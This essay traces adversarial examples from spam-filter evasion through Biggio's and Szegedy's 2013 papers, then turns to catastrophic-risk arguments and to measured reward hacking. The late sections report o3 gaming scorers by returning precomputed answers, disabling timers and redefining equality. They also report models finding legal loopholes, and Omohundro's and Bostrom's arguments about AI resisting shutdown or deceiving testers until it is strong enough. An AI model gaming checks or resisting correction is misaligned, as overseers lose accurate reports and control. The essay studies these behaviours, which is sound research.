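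A real spammer can't see inside the filter, so Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, asked how much one could learn by sending test messages and seeing which ones were blocked. They trained two kinds of filter on 500,000 Hotmail messages that users had labeled, and simulated the spammer's tests. In the typical successful run, the spammer needed to change 10 to 34 words, depending on the filter and the list of words available. Over half the time, this was within 17% of the smallest possible number. The median number of test messages ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, though, and in some runs the spammer never found a starting point. Lowd and Meek defended helping spammers by arguing that researchers have to learn a filter's weaknesses before they can fix them.

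### The two papers of 2013

These filters were linear: each word added a fixed amount to the score, regardless of the other words. By 2010 researchers knew that opponents could fool linear classifiers (programs that sort inputs into categories), and some hoped that nonlinear ones would be safer. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) describes a 2013 study by Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov that seemed to support that hope. The study's most aggressive attack strategy got only 0.025% of malicious PDF files past a nonlinear detector. Battista Biggio's group suspected that this was the wrong strategy for a nonlinear detector, because it suited linear classifiers.

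Šrndić and Laskov joined Biggio's group for the next paper, *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013), presented at a conference in Prague that September. The attack used the classifier's gradient, which measures how the score would respond to a small change in each part of the input. The detectors in the experiment counted certain keywords in a PDF, and the attacker could only add keywords, since removing them might break the file. Five to ten additions almost always got the file past a linear detector.

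Neural networks at first seemed much harder to fool because the search Biggio and colleagues used kept getting stuck in regions where the network's score hardly changed. The search succeeded far more often once it also favored files that resembled legitimate ones. An attacker who could not see the detector but had trained a copy of it on just 100 files did almost as well as one who knew everything about it.

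The other group, which included researchers at Google, Facebook and two universities, was trying to understand what image-recognition networks had learned, not studying attackers. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which appeared online in December 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter the network's answer. According to Biggio and Roli, the group expected changes to the background or to the shape of the object. Instead, the changes were almost invisible. The network classified a whole series of altered photographs as ostriches, although the average alteration was less than 1% of the range from black to white.

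Random noise caused far fewer errors than changes tailored to fool the classifier. In one test, a classifier still got 51% of handwritten digits right after random noise had made them hard for people to read. It got none right after tailored changes about a sixteenth as large as the noise.

The altered images could also fool networks they had not been designed for. With slightly larger changes, images of digits altered to fool one network also fooled a second network 43% of the time, even though the second had been trained on entirely different examples. Random noise of the same size fooled the second network less than 3% of the time. This looks like the same effect that Biggio's group had seen with its copied detectors, and each group has credited its own paper with observing it first.

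There is good evidence that the two groups worked independently. Ian Goodfellow, a coauthor of the Szegedy paper, says in *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) that his earliest written record of Christian Szegedy's work is an email from 2012. Biggio's paper came out after that email and before Szegedy's paper. Each group could still have heard about the other's work privately, but Goodfellow calls the work concurrent and accepts that Biggio published first, and Biggio and Roli call it a parallel discovery. None of the 13 references in the Szegedy paper is to the security literature.

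Biggio's paper cites Dalvi and colleagues, as well as Lowd and Meek, who had built on Dalvi's work. The three security papers therefore belong to one tradition, and the 2013 papers represent two independent discoveries of the same problem.

### Why small changes can add up

A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered a simple explanation. Suppose a program multiplies the brightness of each pixel in an image by a weight, adds up the results, and says "cat" if the total is above zero. If every pixel changes slightly in whichever direction lowers the total, the total falls by

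ε × m × n

where ε is the change to each pixel, m is the average size of the weights, and n is the number of pixels.

If m is 0.02 and ε is 0.01, or 1% of the range from black to white, each pixel lowers the total by only 0.0002. The total then falls by 0.2 in an image with 1,000 pixels and by 20 in one with 100,000. If the total started at 5, the program will still classify the small image as a cat, but not the large one. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the large image's total by only about 0.06. The argument assumes that the weights aren't correspondingly smaller in larger images.

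The same arithmetic applies to evading a spam filter. A spammer changes a few words that each have a large effect on the filter's score, whereas an image has so many pixels that an attacker needs to change each one only slightly.

Goodfellow and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits to fool a simple linear classifier that distinguished 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on the original images to 99% on the altered ones. They changed pixels by a quarter of the brightness range, which was visible, but people could still read the digits easily.

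It is less clear that the argument explains what happens in deep networks, because it assumes that a network behaves almost linearly close to a given image. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption and found that networks were unusually nonlinear in the directions of these misleading changes. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that misleading images lie in rare "pockets" that ordinary test images never reach. According to *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), later work weakened that idea by showing that the images fill dense regions. The same overview describes a third explanation, that networks rely on features that predict the right answer but are easy to disturb.

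### Two questions about the same failure

Biggio's group asked what an opponent would do. Its paper specifies what the attacker wants, knows and can change, then measures how quickly a classifier gets worse as the attacker gains more freedom. Szegedy's group, which was studying what networks learn, was puzzled that a network could do so well on new images yet fail on images that looked identical to them.

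The two questions led to different tests. Measuring a network's sensitivity means finding the smallest change that alters its answer. An attacker benefits from a larger change, because a file that barely passes may fail if the defender adjusts the threshold slightly. Biggio's attacker therefore tries to make the classifier as confident as possible in the wrong answer. Biggio and Roli consider it a misconception that misleading inputs must be changed as little as possible, and attribute it to the original purpose of Szegedy's work.

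Goodfellow, who coined the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write the Szegedy paper, has come to a similar view. He now applies the term to any input that somebody designs to cause a mistake, such as a photo he took of an apple in a mesh bag to confuse an image recognizer. He describes the usual experiment with tiny changes as a toy game, useful for basic research but not representative of real attacks.

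From the start, security researchers framed the problem partly as one of safety. They worried about fraud and malicious software, and Lowd and Meek warned that the incentive to defeat classifiers grows as people use them more widely. But the security researchers saw the danger as coming from people attacking the system, and Szegedy and colleagues did not discuss any danger.

The connection to AI safety came later. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), which Goodfellow co-wrote, called these inputs a concrete safety problem that researchers could work on in the short term. It argued that they show how even simple systems can behave in ways their designers did not intend. This argument is closer to Szegedy's question than to Biggio's because it treats the attack mainly as a way to reveal a flaw in the system.

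### The dispute over when the field began

Research on adversarial examples grew quickly after the Szegedy paper. Biggio and Roli counted more than 150 papers in two years, and objected that many of them implicitly dated the field to 2014, when the Szegedy paper appeared at a conference. They trace the field to Dalvi and colleagues in 2004 and point out that it had its own workshop by 2007. In their view, the newcomers also rediscovered several known techniques, including using a copied classifier to plan an attack.

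Biggio and Roli have an obvious interest in this, since some of the neglected work was theirs. But the dates support them, and so does the timeline in Goodfellow's lecture slides (2016), which begins with Dalvi and puts Biggio before Szegedy.

The later date has persisted anyway. Communications of the ACM's *Learning Securely* mentioned more than a decade of earlier security research, but said that the Szegedy paper "launched the modern wave". The machine learning conference ICLR named that paper runner-up for its 2024 Test of Time award and said the idea had helped start the area of adversarial attacks. AIhub's *#ICML2022 Test of Time award announced* (2022) reports that Biggio and Laskov had won a similar award two years earlier, but for a different paper, about attackers who corrupt a classifier's training data.

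Szegedy's paper attracted more research than Biggio's, although Biggio's had already described attacks that fooled neural networks and a digit recognizer. Goodfellow attributes the difference to timing. Until about 2013, he argues, networks made so many mistakes on ordinary images that one more would not have interested anyone. Once networks began to match people on some benchmarks, researchers became interested in mistakes that no person would make.

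The discovery that image classifiers could be fooled influenced later research more than the earlier discovery that malicious files could evade detection, partly because more people had a reason to care about it. Surprise probably helped too. People expect criminals to disguise malicious files, but few expected a classifier to label a school bus an ostrich after a change too small to see.

### Defenses since then

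An obvious defense is to add misleading inputs, with the right labels, to the training data. In 2014 this reduced one network's error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the test used the same kind of attack as the training. Goodfellow thinks the problem has remained unsolved mainly because the defender usually has to move first, and the attacker can then design a new attack against that defense. With Dalvi's spam filter, the defender instead had the advantage of knowing the spammer's plan.

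Some defenses only hide the gradient. This gives the attacker less information, but the classifier still makes the same mistakes, and an attacker can often find them by using a copy of the classifier.

Defenses can also make a classifier less accurate on ordinary inputs. Goodfellow compared an undefended image classifier with a more robust one and calculated that the robust one was better only if at least about 7% of inputs were attacks. The real threshold could be higher, because a stronger attack might lower the robust classifier's accuracy further.

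Published defenses have continued to fail. Security researcher Carlini (2024) described one that a leading conference had accepted. After its authors supplied a fix, Carlini broke it for the third time by changing one line of code.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a standard vocabulary for attacks on machine learning and the defenses against them, most recently in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). The vocabulary includes evasion, the kind of attack that Biggio and Szegedy studied. NIST says that AI systems "remain vulnerable to attacks" despite the progress of AI, and that the consequences are worse in high-stakes uses.

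The problem has also spread to new uses of AI. *When AI reviews science* (2026) examines whether scientists can trust AI systems to referee their papers, and cites both the security research and the work on deep networks. An author who wants a good review has much the same incentive to fool the system as a spammer who wants to reach an inbox.

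## How independent the communities were

The dates, the reference lists and the researchers' own accounts all indicate that Biggio's and Szegedy's groups worked independently. The evidence is rarely as good in the other cases. Most also raise the questions of whether the outside communities learned of a problem from each other and whether AI safety researchers learned of it from those communities.

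### A test with four outcomes

When two communities have described the same failure, there are four possible verdicts on how they came to do so.

- Independent discovery: each community noticed the failure in its own work.
- Transfer: one community learned of it from the other.
- Common ancestor: both communities learned of it from an older source, and neither learned it from the other.
- Unclear: the evidence fits more than one of these.

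Two research communities that learned of a problem from the same earlier source can appear to have discovered it independently, because neither cites the other. This should be counted as one discovery, even if the communities never had any contact.

Dates are the most reliable evidence, but they can only show that earlier work did not borrow from later work. Sims cannot have taken the idea for his falling creatures from AI safety research in 1994, but the date doesn't show whether safety researchers later took it from him.

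Reference lists show which works researchers knew of by the time they published, not necessarily where they got their ideas. Amodei and colleagues cite 170 works, including a 1994 proposal to formalize Isaac Asimov's rule that robots must not harm people, but they say parts of their paper were inspired by informal posts that two of them had written. Researchers can also come across an earlier paper after finishing their own work and cite it to be fair.

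In their acknowledgments, Amodei and colleagues thank Laurent Orseau for detailed feedback and Ian Goodfellow for helpful discussions. So by 2016, Orseau, who had worked on the delusion box in 2011, and Goodfellow, who had worked on adversarial examples in 2013, were in contact with safety researchers. This is only weak evidence of contact at the time they did that work.

Researchers' own accounts are the most direct evidence, but people forget things and have reputations to protect. Yudkowsky and Hutter disagree over what Hutter once said about AIXI. Goodfellow's dating of Szegedy's work is more convincing because it rests on an email from the time.

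### Why a missing citation proves little

A paper that cites none of the older work on a problem may still have been influenced by that work. Merton observed that some ideas become such common knowledge that people stop citing their source, and eventually few remember who it was. He called this "obliteration by incorporation". Physicists who write about general relativity, for example, rarely cite Einstein's 1915 paper.

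In *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023) measured how often papers mention a discovery without citing its source. They used software to search the full text of about 700,000 physics papers for phrases that point to a particular discovery, such as "quantum discord". They counted a hidden citation when a paper used the phrase but cited none of the works that introduced the idea.

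Meng and colleagues found 343 topics with hidden citations. The founding papers had on average 0.98 hidden citations for every ordinary one. The ratio was 8.8 for the 1981 paper that introduced cosmic inflation, though they consider their figures for individual papers provisional. The chance that a paper mentioning a topic would also cite its founding work fell by about 20% over 20 years, and was lowest for the most-mentioned topics. The pattern in computer science was much the same.

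A paper with a hidden citation often cites another work that does cite the founding paper. This was true of about 60% of such papers in three of the four topics examined most closely. A historian can therefore look for the missing link in the references of the works a paper cites.

This method can detect influence only when people reuse a recognizable phrase. If someone hears about an idea at a conference and describes it in their own words, the search won't find the connection. Names also tend to come late. For 78.8% of the founding papers, the phrase that now identifies the idea doesn't appear in the title or abstract, which suggests that other people usually supplied it. Stories about exploited fitness functions circulated by word of mouth for years before anybody called the behavior specification gaming, and a search for that name would miss those conversations.

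Obliteration can also be too convenient an explanation. Merton suggested it to explain why his early work on focus groups (group interviews used to study opinions) had received so little attention. Morgan (2021), in *Robert Merton and the History of Focus Groups*, checked the citations and found that they did not fit this explanation. They looked more like those of a "sleeping" source, which is neglected for a long time and then rediscovered.

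Obliteration requires an idea to be common knowledge among the people who fail to cite it. That is plausible for an economist who mentions Goodhart's law without a reference, but less so for a machine learning researcher who did not cite Bainbridge in 2016, since there is little sign that her paper was widely known in that field. The researcher could still have absorbed her point indirectly, perhaps from a newspaper article about pilots who trusted the autopilot too much.

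### The test applied to the seven cases

The table gives the earliest known accounts, though people may have noticed the problems earlier. The year 2016 refers to "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The verdicts are about how each problem reached the field of AI safety.

| Problem | First known recognition | First known statement in AI safety | Known link | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited fitness functions | Sims, 1994 | 2016, after an allusion by Bostrom in 2014 | Citations of two evolved circuits | Transfer |
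| Wireheading | Lenat, 1983 | Yudkowsky, 2001 | Yudkowsky quotes Lenat | Transfer (unclear for Ring and Orseau) |
| Measures that become targets | Soviet investigators, by 1940 | 2016 | Citation of Goodhart | Transfer |
| Distribution shift | Box and Scarf, 1950s | 2016 | Citations of Shimodaira and the 2009 book | Transfer |
| Supervising automatic systems | Mackworth, 1948 | 2016 | None known | Unclear, probably independent |
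| Proxy labels | YouTube, 2011–2012 | 2016 | Citations of research on online advertising | Transfer for clicks, probably independent for police and health data |
| Adversarial inputs | Dalvi and colleagues, 2004 | 2016 | Citations of Szegedy and Goodfellow | Transfer |

AI safety researchers borrowed most of these problems, usually openly, but the communities they borrowed from may have discovered them independently of each other. Nothing connects Sims's creatures with Goodhart's formula for the demand for money, or either of them with Lenat's program. If all three are cases of one problem, in which a score doesn't match what its maker wanted, then that problem has at least three independent discoverers outside AI safety.

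In the first row, AI safety researchers may have borrowed the examples more than the idea. Amodei and colleagues describe reward hacking as a generalization of wireheading, which safety writers had discussed since 2001. The evolved circuits helped them show that the problem occurred in real systems. They also argued that reward hacking was probably a deep and general problem because it had appeared in so many domains. That argument doesn't depend on independent discovery, since a problem found in many unrelated systems is widespread even if the researchers who found it knew each other.

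Supervision is the problem that AI safety researchers most likely found for themselves. Amodei and colleagues imagined a user who would need a few hours to judge properly how well a robot had cleaned an office, which is too long to repeat for every training example. They say that their main proposal, a way to learn from occasional rewards, draws heavily on an informal essay by one of them. They also say that a system may try out actions too often or too fast for people to judge, which is close to Bainbridge's argument that nobody can check a computer's decisions in real time. They could have absorbed this idea from human factors research without realizing it, but anyone who pictures a person checking a fast machine might think of it. The verdict remains "unclear" because they don't say what they had read on the subject.

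The evidence of independence is mixed for proxy labels. Amodei and colleagues discuss an advertising system that shows popular ads in larger type, which attracts more clicks and makes clicks a less reliable sign of which ads are useful. They took this example from machine learning research on ad placement. They also cite six works on fairness, but they don't discuss police or hospital records. Lum and Isaac published their study of Oakland in the same year.

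Fairness research and AI safety share one influence here, Donald Campbell. AI safety researchers now cite Campbell's law, and Jacobs and Wallach examined risk scores using convergent validity, an idea he helped introduce in 1959. But Lum and Isaac didn't need Campbell's work to see that police records leave out crimes the police never find.

### Safety and ethics researchers today

Two recent studies measured how far apart research on AI safety and AI ethics now is. AI ethics includes most work on algorithmic fairness.

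In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller found that 83.1% of co-authorship ties stayed within safety or within ethics. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model discard papers that were mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers, and the 83.1% figure covers ties among people with at least two of them.

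In the abstract, Roytburg and Miller also write that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields, but the figure in their detailed results is for authors. The 5% of authors with the most connections lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When they shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random among the same authors, the figure was still 86.4%. Nearly all of this concentration therefore comes from a few people having a great many coauthors, which would be true whatever the two groups were.

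Co-authorship gives better evidence of a divide. Chains of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9% of the possible pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% when the labels were assigned at random. But the fields do overlap, since just over half of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers had work that matched keywords from both lists.

The main weakness of using collaboration to judge independence is that people read far more widely than they collaborate. Amodei and colleagues learned about the evolved radio without writing a paper with Bird or Layzell. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that they measured social separation and could not rule out an exchange of ideas.

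Citations would be a closer measure of whether researchers read each other's work, but they are harder to interpret than co-authorship. *What holds AI safety together?*, a forum post by social science PhD students that covers 200 AI safety papers, uses co-authorship for this reason. It found that people who had listed more than one affiliation made up less than 10% of all authors but over 60% of the quarter who most often link other authors. This suggests that people who change institutions help to connect the field. But the students chose the papers by hand and looked only at links within AI safety.

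*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared what AI ethics and AI safety researchers write about. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 1,770 papers from the two main ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers, mostly from the websites of laboratories and individual researchers. One of them read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three kinds of risk and three kinds of remedy.

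AI safety and AI ethics researchers both studied transparency, reproducibility and governance. Both also studied distribution shift, but safety researchers mostly asked how much worse a system would perform, while ethics researchers often asked whether it would become less fair. Wireheading, reward hacking and scalable oversight were safety topics. Automation bias and excessive trust in machines, long studied in human factors research, appeared mainly among the ethics topics. This fits the idea that safety researchers came to the problem of supervision independently, and that human factors research reached AI mainly through ethics.

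Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also found that the language of safety abstracts had moved closer to that of ethics abstracts. They say some of this convergence may come from AI writing tools, which make scientific prose more uniform. They also warn that separated fields can "rediscover" each other's concepts without citing them. Their method could not detect this, because titles and abstracts don't show what a paper cites.

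Neither study provides much evidence about the seven cases, because both start too late. The conference papers that Roytburg and Miller used begin in 2020, and the ethics papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used begin in 2018. Most of the problems had been documented for decades by then. The studies also leave out economics, human factors and evolutionary computation. Comparing reference lists from before 2016 across all the communities would be more useful.

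### Cybernetics as a common ancestor

Several of the communities might have inherited their problem from cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The mathematician Norbert Wiener (not the Wiener of "Flight-Deck Automation") named the subject in a 1948 book. Its central idea is feedback, as when a thermostat measures a room's temperature, compares it with a target and switches the heating on or off.

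A thermostat already has one of the failures on the list. If someone holds a candle under it, the heating goes off and the room gets cold, because the thermostat controls its own reading, which normally follows the room's temperature but doesn't have to. A reward-seeking agent with a delusion box fails in the same way, except that the agent alters its own input.

Cybernetics brought together engineers, psychologists, biologists and social scientists, so it could have spread an idea to many fields at once. Several of the cases show traces of it. Gordon Pask, who built the electrochemical ear that Bird and Layzell cited, was a cyberneticist. Bainbridge's inexperienced operator, who overshoots and then overcorrects, behaves like a badly adjusted feedback system. The models that Lucas criticized have the same form as the ones control engineers use. Amodei and colleagues cite several works on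 control theory, including one on H-infinity control, a method of designing for the worst disturbance.

They don't cite Wiener or W. Ross Ashby, the two best-known writers on cybernetics. Obliteration is a reasonable explanation here, since "feedback" has become an everyday word and hardly anyone who uses it gives a source.

But a community can inherit a way of describing systems without inheriting knowledge of how they fail. Lucas objected that households, unlike a room with a thermostat, anticipate what their controller, the government, will do. The engineering models had left this out. The loophole in Bird and Layzell's fitness function had nothing to do with Pask's ear, and Sims could see that his creatures were falling over just by watching them.

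The dates are also evidence against cybernetics having influenced the older cases. Mackworth began his experiments during the war, before Wiener's book appeared. Wiener's warning that a machine might carry out a purpose its users did not really want came in 1960, after Ridgway's article on performance measures and Scarf's on inventories. The warning could have influenced the later cases, but Lenat, Sims and Goodhart each described a failure in their own program, simulation or equation, and there is no sign that any of them got the idea from Wiener.

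## Local failures and catastrophic risks

Communities that worked independently may still have recognized different problems. Sims's creatures fell over because of a flaw in his score for walking, which he fixed. AI safety writers describe the same kind of flaw as a possible cause of catastrophe.

### Reading later ideas into earlier work

The philosopher Alfred North Whitehead remarked that everything important has been said before by somebody who did not discover it. In 1968 Merton warned against what he called adumbrationism, the habit of searching old texts for faint versions of ideas that somebody worked out later. He thought that people who have made a discovery draw specific conclusions from it and follow them up, while those who only foreshadow it say something vaguely similar and move on.

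People looking for forerunners of AI safety can easily make this mistake. A reader who knows about reward hacking will immediately recognize it in Ridgway's employment interviewers, but Ridgway was writing about how managers judge their staff.

In *Energy Conservation as an Example of Simultaneous Discovery* (1959), the historian Thomas Kuhn identified twelve scientists who had arrived at the conservation of energy, or something like it, mostly in the 1830s and 1840s. James Joule, Hermann von Helmholtz and two others stated a general principle and supported it with numbers. Sadi Carnot and three others calculated an exchange rate between heat and work. Michael Faraday and three more described heat, electricity and motion as forms of a single force that could not be created or destroyed.

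Kuhn concluded that these scientists had mostly said different things. In his essay, he wrote that they had grasped "essential parts of the concept of energy and its conservation" (quoted in *Kuhn Revisited*, a 2026 conference paper). Only someone who already knew the finished theory could tell that they had all been working on the same subject.

*Kuhn Revisited* expands the list to 20 scientists and reports that nearly all of them had contact with some of the others or knew of their work. For example, a confused argument by the chemist Justus von Liebig about a "vital force" in living things prompted both Helmholtz and Julius Robert Mayer to think about energy. The scientists said different things, and they were also less independent than the usual story suggests.

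Kuhn makes a related point about oxygen in *Anomaly and the Emergence of Scientific Discoveries*. Joseph Priestley collected the gas in the 1770s but took it for ordinary air with an ingredient missing, while Antoine Lavoisier came to see it as a distinct gas and rebuilt chemistry around it. Kuhn argues that a new fact is not quite a scientific fact until scientists have adjusted their theories so that they expect it. By that standard, an engineer who patches a test after a program cheats has not yet discovered reward hacking. Weimer had nonetheless observed a program cheating, just as Priestley had collected oxygen.

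Economists have debated a stricter test, which counts only a writer's central message and ignores passing remarks. Don Patinkin used it in *Anticipations of the General Theory?* (1984) to judge whether a group of Swedish economists or the Polish economist Michał Kalecki had anticipated John Maynard Keynes's theory of employment. He rejected both claims because these economists had worked mainly on other problems. Jürgen Backhaus objected in *Keynes's German Contenders 1932-1944* that the test neglects what sociologists already knew about how knowledge develops.

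Sims would fail Patinkin's test because the falling creatures were an aside in a paper about evolving behavior. Bainbridge would pass because her whole subject was the difficulty of supervising automatic machinery. Goodhart would probably fail, although the problem is now named after him. The test helps determine what a writer meant to say, but it can exclude remarks that turn out to matter.

### Four claims about the same failure

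A more direct way to compare the communities is to list the four claims someone has to believe, beyond the failure itself, to consider it a catastrophic risk. A person can accept some of these claims and reject others.

- Generality: the failure comes from something that many systems share, so it will keep appearing in new ones.
- Growth with capability: the failure gets worse as systems become better at pursuing their objectives.
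- Resistance: the system may evade or prevent attempts to correct it.
- Irreversible harm: the damage could be very large, and people could not undo it.

Each claim removes a reason to leave the failure to ordinary engineering. Whoever finds an isolated bug can fix it. Waiting makes sense if the failure becomes rarer as systems improve. A fault that does not resist correction stays where it is until somebody repairs it, and people who survive an accident can learn from it.

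The table shows which claims each community made before it took up ideas from AI safety. Agent theorists are a partial exception, because some of them were already in contact with safety writers.

| Community | General | Worse with capability | Resists correction | Large, irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary computation | Yes | No | No | No |
| Agent theory | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
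| Economics and management | Yes | Partly (worse with use) | Partly (people find ways around rules) | No |
| Statistics | Yes | No | No | No |
| Human factors | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, in single accidents |
| Algorithmic fairness | Yes | Partly (worse with adoption) | No | Large, but often correctable |
| Computer security | Yes | No | Yes, by human attackers | No |

All seven communities recognized that the failures they had found were general. Sims expected evolving creatures to find any bug that leaked energy, and Campbell proposed a law about social statistics. These generalizations are the best argument that the communities did more than record isolated bugs, though each generalized about its own kind of system.

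Outside AI, human factors researchers came closest to making the full case for catastrophic risk. Bainbridge expected supervision to get harder as automation improved, and she advised engineers not to build a plant if they could not prevent an unacceptable failure. However, the machines she described did not work against their operators.

Few communities claimed that a system might resist correction. Ofria's organisms evaded his test, but he did not conclude that capable programs would generally evade correction. Security researchers assumed an intelligent opponent from the start, but this was a person outside the system. AI safety writers treated the system itself as a possible opponent. Hutter considered that an agent might threaten its teachers, and Ring and Orseau considered that one might eliminate threats to its delusion box, but neither work described a catastrophe for humanity.

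### Early versions of the larger argument

Norbert Wiener made much of the larger argument in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in 1960. He started from a checkers program by Arthur Samuel of IBM, which had learned to play better than Samuel did. Wiener rejected the common view that a machine can never go beyond its makers. His argument goes like this:

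1. A machine that learns can find strategies its makers did not foresee.
2. It may also act so fast that people do not understand what it is doing until it has finished.
3. People therefore cannot count on stepping in when it goes wrong.
4. So before they start the machine, they have to make sure that its purpose is what they really want.

Wiener's most serious example was a machine that learns to wage war by playing war games. If the rules for scoring victory did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points at the cost of the country's survival. He compared such machines to the magic charm in W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a father wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death.

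Samuel published a reply later that year, arguing that a machine has no will of its own and that, apart from malfunctions, nothing comes out of it that people did not put in. But Wiener's argument holds even if machines have no will, because it requires only that people put in the wrong purpose and cannot intervene in time. Samuel's own program had shown that people may not foresee the consequences of their instructions.

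Wiener clearly made three of the four claims. On the fourth, resistance, he argued mainly that people would be too slow to intervene, though he also compared intelligent machines to slaves and doubted that anything could be both completely intelligent and completely obedient. The overall argument was his article's central message, so it passes Patinkin's test. He connected a wrong objective to catastrophe before there was a field of AI safety to learn this from, but he did not divide the problem into topics that researchers could work on.

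The statistician I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He mostly treated control as a condition for this, not as a problem to study, and he thought human survival depended on building such a machine soon.

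Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that an AI system could have reasons to resist human intervention. He used the economic theory of rational choice, in which an agent picks whatever action best serves its goals. A robot whose only goal is to win at chess will win fewer games if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent this. It also has reasons to stop people from changing its goal and to acquire more computers. It has these reasons even if no designer gave it a desire to survive. Omohundro also discussed Lenat's self-crediting rule as an example of corruption that a rational system would have reason to guard against.

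Omohundro's argument is weakest in assuming that the robot plans far ahead to satisfy a stable goal. A chess program that only searches for good moves on the board would not protect its power supply, because its search doesn't include the power supply. His conclusion therefore depends on how closely future systems resemble the agents of economic theory.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom combined all four claims into one argument. He said that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal, so a machine would not become benevolent just by becoming smarter. Like Omohundro, he held that many different goals give an agent reasons to protect itself and acquire resources. As an example of a badly stated goal, he imagined telling a powerful machine to make people smile, which it might do by paralyzing their faces into permanent grins.

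Bostrom also explained why testing might not reveal the danger. A weak system that wants something its makers would forbid does best by cooperating until it is strong enough to succeed without them. In tests, it would behave like a safe system. He called the moment when it stops cooperating the treacherous turn. If the system had by then gained a decisive advantage over everyone else, people would be unable to correct their mistake. Critics can accept that reward hacking occurs and still reject this argument, for example by doubting that one system could get so far ahead or that training would produce a system that hides its aims until it is strong enough to act on them.

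These writers were not all independent, since Bostrom drew on Good and Omohundro. Even independent agreement would not prove them right. Merton thought multiple discoveries generally confirmed a finding, but acknowledged that people had occasionally reached the same error independently.

### Whether the failure is general

Researchers can now test parts of the argument on large language models. In June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* how OpenAI's o3 behaved on two sets of tasks in software and AI research.

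On one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring system had already computed the right answer to compare against, and o3's program found that answer in memory and returned it. The program also disabled the timing mechanism, so it appeared almost infinitely fast. On another task, o3 redefined "equals" so that any comparison with its answer came out true.

METR found that an early version of o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad collection of tasks. It cheated in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, which is more than 43 times as often. On one of those tasks, it eventually cheated every time. METR suggests that o3 may have cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring program, or because the tasks were harder. METR saw similar behavior in OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but did not measure how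 often each model cheated.

METR may have missed some cases. It had two ways to find them: inspecting unusually high scores and having another model read the transcripts. When it tried both on an older model, both methods found the same two cases, the transcript reader alone found two more, and the score check alone found one.

Unlike the systems in these cases, earlier ones such as Sims's creatures could not have known what their designers intended, because they had no concept of walking or of a fair test. When METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan to steal the precomputed answer was what the user wanted, it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, though, it reliably defended its cheating as acceptable. METR also tried adding different instructions to a task's prompt, running each version 20 times. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. When the prompt presented the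 task as help for scientists whose research had real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of the 20 runs.

METR's human testers also earned more for higher scores, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a comparable way. However, the testers had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why the failure is so general. Developers train language models on ratings from people or other models, or on automatic checks such as software tests. Each method has to reduce something complicated, like whether an answer is honest and useful, to a simple score, so very different answers can get the same score. A checker that looks only at the final result of a math problem gives the same reward to a careful solution and a lucky guess with invented reasoning,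 and training will favor whichever is easier to produce.

This explains how one weakness could appear in many kinds of training, but it is still a hypothesis that organizes earlier findings. Wang and colleagues also list goal misgeneralization as a term for the same or closely related failures. But in Langosco's CoinRun experiment, the agent learned the wrong goal even though the reward was correct. A broad enough definition makes almost any problem look general, a risk Merton saw in reading old texts.

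Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether models would exploit laws and regulations as well as computer tests. They built 72 simulated settings, 32 of them based on real rules whose loopholes the authorities had later closed. One was the American rule on prearranged share sales by company insiders. The researchers removed the later corrections and trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, as follows:

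1. The model reads the rules and how the simulation scores outcomes, then writes a plan in ordinary language.
2. Another model translates the plan into actions, works out their effects and scores the result.
3. Training rewards plans that score well and obey the rules.
4. When a plan exploits a loophole, the researchers add a rule that closes it, and the cycle starts again.

The trained model found 61% of the historical loopholes, although it was never instructed to look for them. Of the strategies it found, 91% matched a known loophole. It tended to rediscover the loopholes in the order in which the authorities had closed them.

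However, sampling many plans from the same model without this training found 54% of the loopholes. The original model's training data may have included some of these cases, since the researchers took them from news reports, forums and policy documents. To reduce that problem, Liu and colleagues also used 20 invented settings and rewrote them as 20 fictional worlds. The study simulated all effects on society, so it is evidence that models can find loopholes in rules, but not that they have harmed anyone by doing so.

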